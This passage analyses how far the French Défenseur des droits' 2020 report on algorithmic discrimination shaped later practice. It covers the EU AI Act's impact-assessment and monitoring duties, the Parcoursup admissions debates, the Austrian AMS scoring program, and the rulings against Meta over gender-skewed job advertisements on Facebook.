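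The Défenseur proposed either naming discrimination expressly in these assessments, which would be easy and sensible, or making the assessments compulsory for all algorithmic processing. The second option would cover even low-risk programs such as spam filters. It also fits poorly with the end of the report, where the Défenseur leaves open whether stricter duties should depend on the level of risk.

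The report's model was Canada, where federal institutions have had to assess their automated decision systems since 1 April 2020. Officials answer an online questionnaire about the planned system, its data, the people it will affect and the safeguards. Their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. At the higher levels the institution must do more, such as have outside experts review the system and leave the final decision to a person. The Canadian rules do not bind private companies.

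The Défenseur calls these assessments "audits", although the officials are assessing their own project. The 2020 report mentions audits in the Canadian example and in an open question about whether audit or certification would be enough to protect people's rights, but does not make them a separate recommendation. The Institut Montaigne did propose giving the state or a third party the capacity to audit high-impact algorithms.

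The AI Act mostly relies on firms to assess their own systems. Among systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, only biometric ones may need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 77 lets equality bodies check afterwards by obtaining the documentation that firms keep under the Act, through the market surveillance authority, if they need it for their work. This could help the Défenseur considerably, but firms will not have to produce most of that documentation until the high-risk duties apply.

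Article 27 of the Act comes closest to the Défenseur's proposal. It requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and lets them reuse parts of their GDPR assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that score people for credit or for life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers that use recruitment software, even though recruitment is one of the 2020 report's main concerns.

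The Défenseur wanted algorithms to be monitored regularly after launch, as medicines are for side effects. The Institut Montaigne also compared algorithms with medicines, but it proposed the complementary step of testing them before use, as in clinical trials. Side-effect monitoring relies heavily on patients and doctors to notice and report problems, whereas victims of a biased algorithm seldom notice the bias. Monitoring algorithms would therefore have to include regular comparisons between groups, which again raises the problem of ethnic data. Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers to collect and analyse information on how their high-risk systems perform in use, and the European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance.

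| Subject | The 2020 proposal | The AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach designers and users about discrimination and bias | Providers and deployers support staff's AI literacy | Applies, in weakened form |
| Data and bias | Research on measuring bias and on fair learning | Providers of high-risk systems look for bias and correct it; strictly limited use of sensitive data | Duty from December 2027; use of sensitive data allowed now |
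| Explanation | Duties for public and private algorithms; criteria open to third parties | Explanation for the person affected by a high-risk system | Formally applies, but of doubtful use before December 2027 |
| Impact assessment | Cover discrimination expressly, or assess all algorithms | Assessment by public bodies and some private deployers | From December 2027 |
| Monitoring | Regular checks after launch | Monitoring by providers of high-risk systems | In practice from December 2027 |

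Systems already in use before the December 2027 deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. But if those systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Did France need new rules?

The Institut Montaigne argued in March 2020 against both a general law on algorithmic bias and systematic state checks. It reasoned that discrimination law already applied to software, and that a special law written with so little experience of the problem could block innovation without correcting the bias. In its view, experience with the GDPR had also shown that no authority could check every use of personal data in advance. The Institut found few public examples of algorithmic bias in France or continental Europe.

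The two positions are fairly close and differ mainly on algorithms with less impact, which the Institut would mostly have left alone. The Défenseur did not ask for a single law on bias or for state approval of every algorithm. The Institut wanted stricter requirements for algorithms that affect fundamental rights, safety or essential services, including transparency about their data and aims and a right to appeal. It preferred to introduce these through good practice, existing law and additions to the rules of particular sectors.

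The best reply to the Institut is that discrimination law helps only if somebody can find the discrimination. Hardly anyone has the data to detect a case, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that there are few. The Institut conceded part of this in a heading of its report, which describes the application of existing law to algorithms as imperfect and difficult. Most firms also lacked a clear enough legal basis for the tests with sensitive data that the Institut proposed, and the EU had to write new law to provide one.

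Later events have better supported the Institut's doubts about whether a general law would be workable. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union acknowledged that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case reviewed the changes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In December 2026, someone in France who suspects that a recruitment program discriminates must still rely mainly on the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law.

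## Did the report influence French debate and practice?

There is very little sign that the 2020 report changed what anyone other than its authors did. Others have cited it, but this shows only that they knew of it. Its authors have built on it in plenty of later work, which shows that they still stand by it. The strongest evidence of influence would be an outsider, such as a minister, a judge or a company, doing something because of the report that they would not have done otherwise.

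### Parliament

The clearest citation of the report comes from the Assemblée nationale's inquiry into racism. On 17 November 2020 the rapporteur, Caroline Abadie, questioned Thomas Dautieu of the CNIL. She quoted the report's statement that discriminatory effects most often come from a combination of several neutral criteria, and asked him for an example outside recruitment.

According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, Dautieu gave the example of a landlord, who can end up discriminating by combining an applicant's previous address, nationality and income. These are poor examples of neutral criteria, because place of residence, nationality and economic vulnerability are protected characteristics in French law. He was more convincing when he added that a program can gradually become discriminatory on its own as it comes to give more weight to some criteria than others. The CNIL therefore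 insisted on regular checks, much as the report had.

Abadie then asked about Parcoursup. Dautieu replied that the CNIL had received complaints about the universities' own algorithms but had not audited them all. It wanted pupils to have access to the source code of every one, so that people could check the criteria and their weights. Abadie doubted that this was enough, since an applicant's lycée might still cause discrimination when combined with another seemingly neutral criterion. Dautieu repeated that being able to audit algorithms was essential, then discussed doctors who need to question a program's advice.

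He did not really answer her objection. It was a good one, because source code shows a university's criteria but not how many applicants from each group were admitted.

The inquiry's final report, *Rapport d'information sur l'émergence et l'évolution des différentes formes de racisme* (Reda and Abadie, 2021), makes little use of this. It repeats the point about neutral criteria without crediting the 2020 report, and warns that algorithmic bias reaches far beyond social networks. It then turns to the EU's draft Digital Services Act, which would require the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

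Their 57 recommendations do not include impact assessments of algorithms, research on biased software or wider transparency duties. One would extend compulsory training on non-discrimination from firms with more than 300 employees to those with more than 50. Another would require large employers to examine themselves for racial discrimination twice in five years. This might uncover a biased recruitment program, but the recommendation does not mention algorithms.

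The Défenseur des droits did not give the 2020 report much prominence either. In December 2020 the new office-holder, Claire Hédon, sent the inquiry a written opinion on discrimination based on origin. At the start she highlighted *Discriminations et origines*, which the institution had published in June 2020, only weeks after the report on algorithms. Reda and Abadie also drew on the report on origins.

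One idea associated with the 2020 report did appear in Reda and Abadie's list, but they credit it to the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, which had proposed it in February 2020, three months before the report on algorithms came out. Recommendation 55 would hide the name of an applicant's lycée in Parcoursup and replace it with an indicator of how strictly the school marks. If a lycée's pupils averaged 15 out of 20 in class but only 12 in the final exams, for example, a university could allow for the generous marking without knowing which school it was.

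In 2026, two members of parliament again suggested removing the lycée's name from the files that universities receive, according to AFP's *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026). They also wanted a database of the universities' local algorithms that educational institutions could access, whereas the 2020 report had called for third parties in general to be able to see an algorithm's criteria. A written question published by the Assemblée nationale traces the idea of hiding the lycée to the Défenseur in 2019 and the Cour des comptes in 2020. The Défenseur can therefore claim some influence on this debate, but through the Parcoursup decision of January 2019, which the 2020 report only cites.

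### What the two institutions did next

At the November 2020 hearing, Dautieu said that the CNIL's recommendation on recruitment dated from 2004, when computing was very different. A working group was interviewing software designers, unions and recruitment firms to update it. The CNIL published the resulting guide in January 2023, with one sheet written jointly with the Défenseur des droits. The partnership thus continued after the seminar and produced guidance for recruiters, whom the 2020 report was meant to reach. But Dautieu attributed the revision to the age of the old text and the spread of algorithms in hiring, so the CNIL might well have written a new guide without the report.

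The Défenseur published a report on biometric technologies in 2021. Facial recognition had been just one example in the 2020 report. The new report covered a narrower range of technology but considered fundamental rights in general, not only equality. The Défenseur also worked on the AI Act with Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, as it had promised in 2020. In February 2024, it issued a legal sheet on algorithmic discrimination.

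The AI Act lets equality bodies obtain firms' documentation. Every other member of Equinet had the same interest in this provision as the Défenseur des droits, so the French report was at most a small part of the reason for it.

The most substantial follow-up is the Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (November 2024). It cites the 2020 report in its opening pages, treats the risk of automated discrimination as well established, and gives a better European example than any in the earlier report.

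In 2019 the Austrian employment agency, AMS, developed a program that scored unemployed people on their chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. Group A supposedly needed no help, group B could get retraining and support, and group C received less help from the agency and was sent to other institutions. The program lowered the scores of women, people with disabilities and people over 30. Having children lowered a woman's score but not a man's. The Austrian data protection authority declared the system illegal, and although the agency won on appeal, it stopped using the program after the controversy.

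The objection to the AMS algorithm is that an agency which gives less help to people with poor prospects can make those prospects worse, even if the algorithm's weights described the Austrian labour market accurately. In 2020 the Défenseur could only suggest that employment data might lead an algorithm to rate women lower, and AMS is a real public system known to lower a person's score for being a woman.

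The 2024 report is also more specific about human review. In 2020 the Défenseur said only that human intervention should not be "merely symbolic". The Défenseur now says that an official must take a positive, concrete and significant step of their own, so clicking "validate" without checking anything does not count. An official can meet this test by, for example, doing the same task separately and then choosing between the two results. The official must also have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

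The Constitutional Council has held that no decision on an application made through Parcoursup, the national university admissions platform, may rest on an algorithm alone. The Défenseur doubts that practice matches the law. The number of applications makes human review difficult. In 2018 the law degree at Paris I university received 14,777 applications, and committees have about a month to rank them. Ten people working for 20 days would each have to read about 74 a day.

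The Défenseur also says more than it did in 2020 about how algorithms can help. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective institute of political studies, wrote its own program to rank applicants. The program measures how far pupils' marks are above or below their class average, so pupils gain nothing from a school that marks everyone generously. It also favours scholarship holders and pupils from lycées in a national scheme for equal opportunity. The Défenseur compares the applicants this program would shortlist in 2023 with those the ministry's standard tool would choose.

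| Share of shortlisted applicants, 2023 | Ministry's tool | Sciences Po Bordeaux's program |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the equal-opportunity scheme | 3% | 19% |
| Scholarship holders | 5% | 12% |
| Pupils from the overseas departments and territories | 3.5% | 8.5% |

The institute intended these effects, and the figures do not cover how the students later did on the course. But they are good evidence that the choice of criteria can change who gets in, and that an institution can measure the change before it decides.

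The sequel is narrower in other respects. It covers individual decisions by public services, which leaves out private recruiters, and it explicitly leaves the risks of discrimination for later work. After four years of publications, the Défenseur also admits that it still receives few complaints about algorithms, because people contest the result of a decision more often than the process behind it. This fits the 2020 report's argument that victims seldom notice algorithmic discrimination.

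### Job advertisements on Facebook

The best example of the Défenseur acting on the report's findings is a case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. It began when Global Witness, an international campaign group, placed job advertisements on Facebook in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa and looked at who saw them. According to CNN, Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. In one test, women made up 79% of the audience for the preschool jobs, as HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports.

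That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because more women than men may have been online. The contrast between the two jobs is much stronger evidence, because a surplus of women on Facebook cannot explain why the job ads for mechanics went mainly to men.

When Global Witness made an earlier complaint in the United Kingdom, a Facebook spokesperson said the system tried to show people the ads that would interest them most. This neutral aim can turn a small difference in interest between men and women into the almost total exclusion of one sex. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of every 1,000 women would click on an ad for a preschool job, and 10 of every 1,000 men. An employer pays for 1,000 people to see it. If Facebook shows it to 500 women and 500 men, it can expect 20 clicks, and if it shows it only to women, 30. A program designed to maximise clicks will therefore show the ad only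 to women, and the men who would have been interested will never see it.

The findings led to four complaints by women's and human rights groups in France and the Netherlands. The Dutch case finished first. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook mainly showed women typically female jobs, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). CNN also reports that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate.

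That last point bears on how anyone can prove discrimination by an algorithm, a question the Défenseur had left open in 2020. The Dutch complainants could not see inside Facebook's system, but they could show a pattern from outside, which Meta then had to explain. This is more practical than waiting for a company to publish its code, at least when outsiders can run tests. They can test Facebook by buying advertisements, but they cannot easily submit thousands of invented applicants to Parcoursup.

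The French complainants were Global Witness, the Fondation des Femmes and the association Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des droits ruled in their favour, finding that Facebook's system for distributing job offers indirectly discriminated by treating users differently because of their sex. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure their job advertisements did not discriminate, and gave them three months to respond.

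Meta rejected the ruling on 4 November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The Défenseur can't fine a company, so the ruling put pressure on Meta without forcing it to change anything. The ruling still went well beyond the 2020 report, which had only described how such discrimination might happen. This time the Défenseur applied equality law to a private company's algorithm and named the company.

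The 2020 report probably did not cause the case. Campaigners supplied the evidence, and the Défenseur could already act under the law of 2008. The Dutch institute had reached the same conclusion eight months earlier under Dutch law. Even if the French decision cited the 2020 report, this would show only that the Défenseur was building on its own work.

### Risk scores for family benefits

France's local family-benefit offices (caisses d'allocations familiales, or CAF) use risk scores to help decide which claimants to check for errors and fraud. The 2020 report discusses its main Dutch example, SyRI, at some length, but mentions French data mining for benefit checks only by citing a 2014 government document in a footnote. The Défenseur missed an opportunity to examine a similar French system.

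It returned to the subject in 2024 and asked whether the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores also covers the CAF scores. If it does, having an official carry out the check afterwards does not exempt the benefit offices from the rules on automated decisions.

The argument for this is that a high score can expose a family to an investigation that a neighbour with a low score never faces. The argument against it is that the score does not cut anyone's benefits, and an official still has to establish the facts. The Constitutional Council reasoned similarly about a program that collects online content to find tax fraud, seeing no fully automated decision because tax officials corroborate the results and assess each person's situation. The outcome for the CAF may therefore depend on whether a court considers selection for a check a significant effect in itself.

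In October 2024 a group of 15 organisations, including the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État under both data protection and equality law. There is little reason to credit the report for this, although the 2020 partnership was meant to encourage challenges that combine the two. The Défenseur was already criticising benefit-fraud checks in 2017, and the SCHUFA ruling gave opponents a much stronger legal argument than the report could.

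### The case against strong influence

The 2020 report was one of many on algorithms. The Villani report and the CNIL's report on ethics had already raised most of its themes, and the Institut Montaigne had published a longer study of algorithmic bias in March 2020. A member of parliament who wanted to regulate algorithms in 2021 could have drawn on any of these, so a proposal's resemblance to the 2020 report's recommendations is not evidence that the report influenced it.

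Similarities between the report and the AI Act are also weak evidence of the report's influence. Both address training, human oversight and discrimination, but the European Commission had already published ethical guidelines on several of these subjects in April 2019. In February 2020 it proposed stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, an approach that became the basis of the Act. The Defender of Rights cites both Commission documents in the English version of the report, so the Commission influenced the report rather than the reverse.

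There is some evidence that the 2020 report had an influence. Abadie quoted its sentence on neutral criteria in November 2020, and four months later her inquiry's report made the same point in similar words. The 2020 report very likely supplied that idea, though nobody credited it. It may have influenced other readers in the same way, particularly lawyers and officials who had no reason to cite it. But in Abadie's case the idea did not lead to a recommendation, and a change in vocabulary is a modest effect for a report that called for new legal duties.
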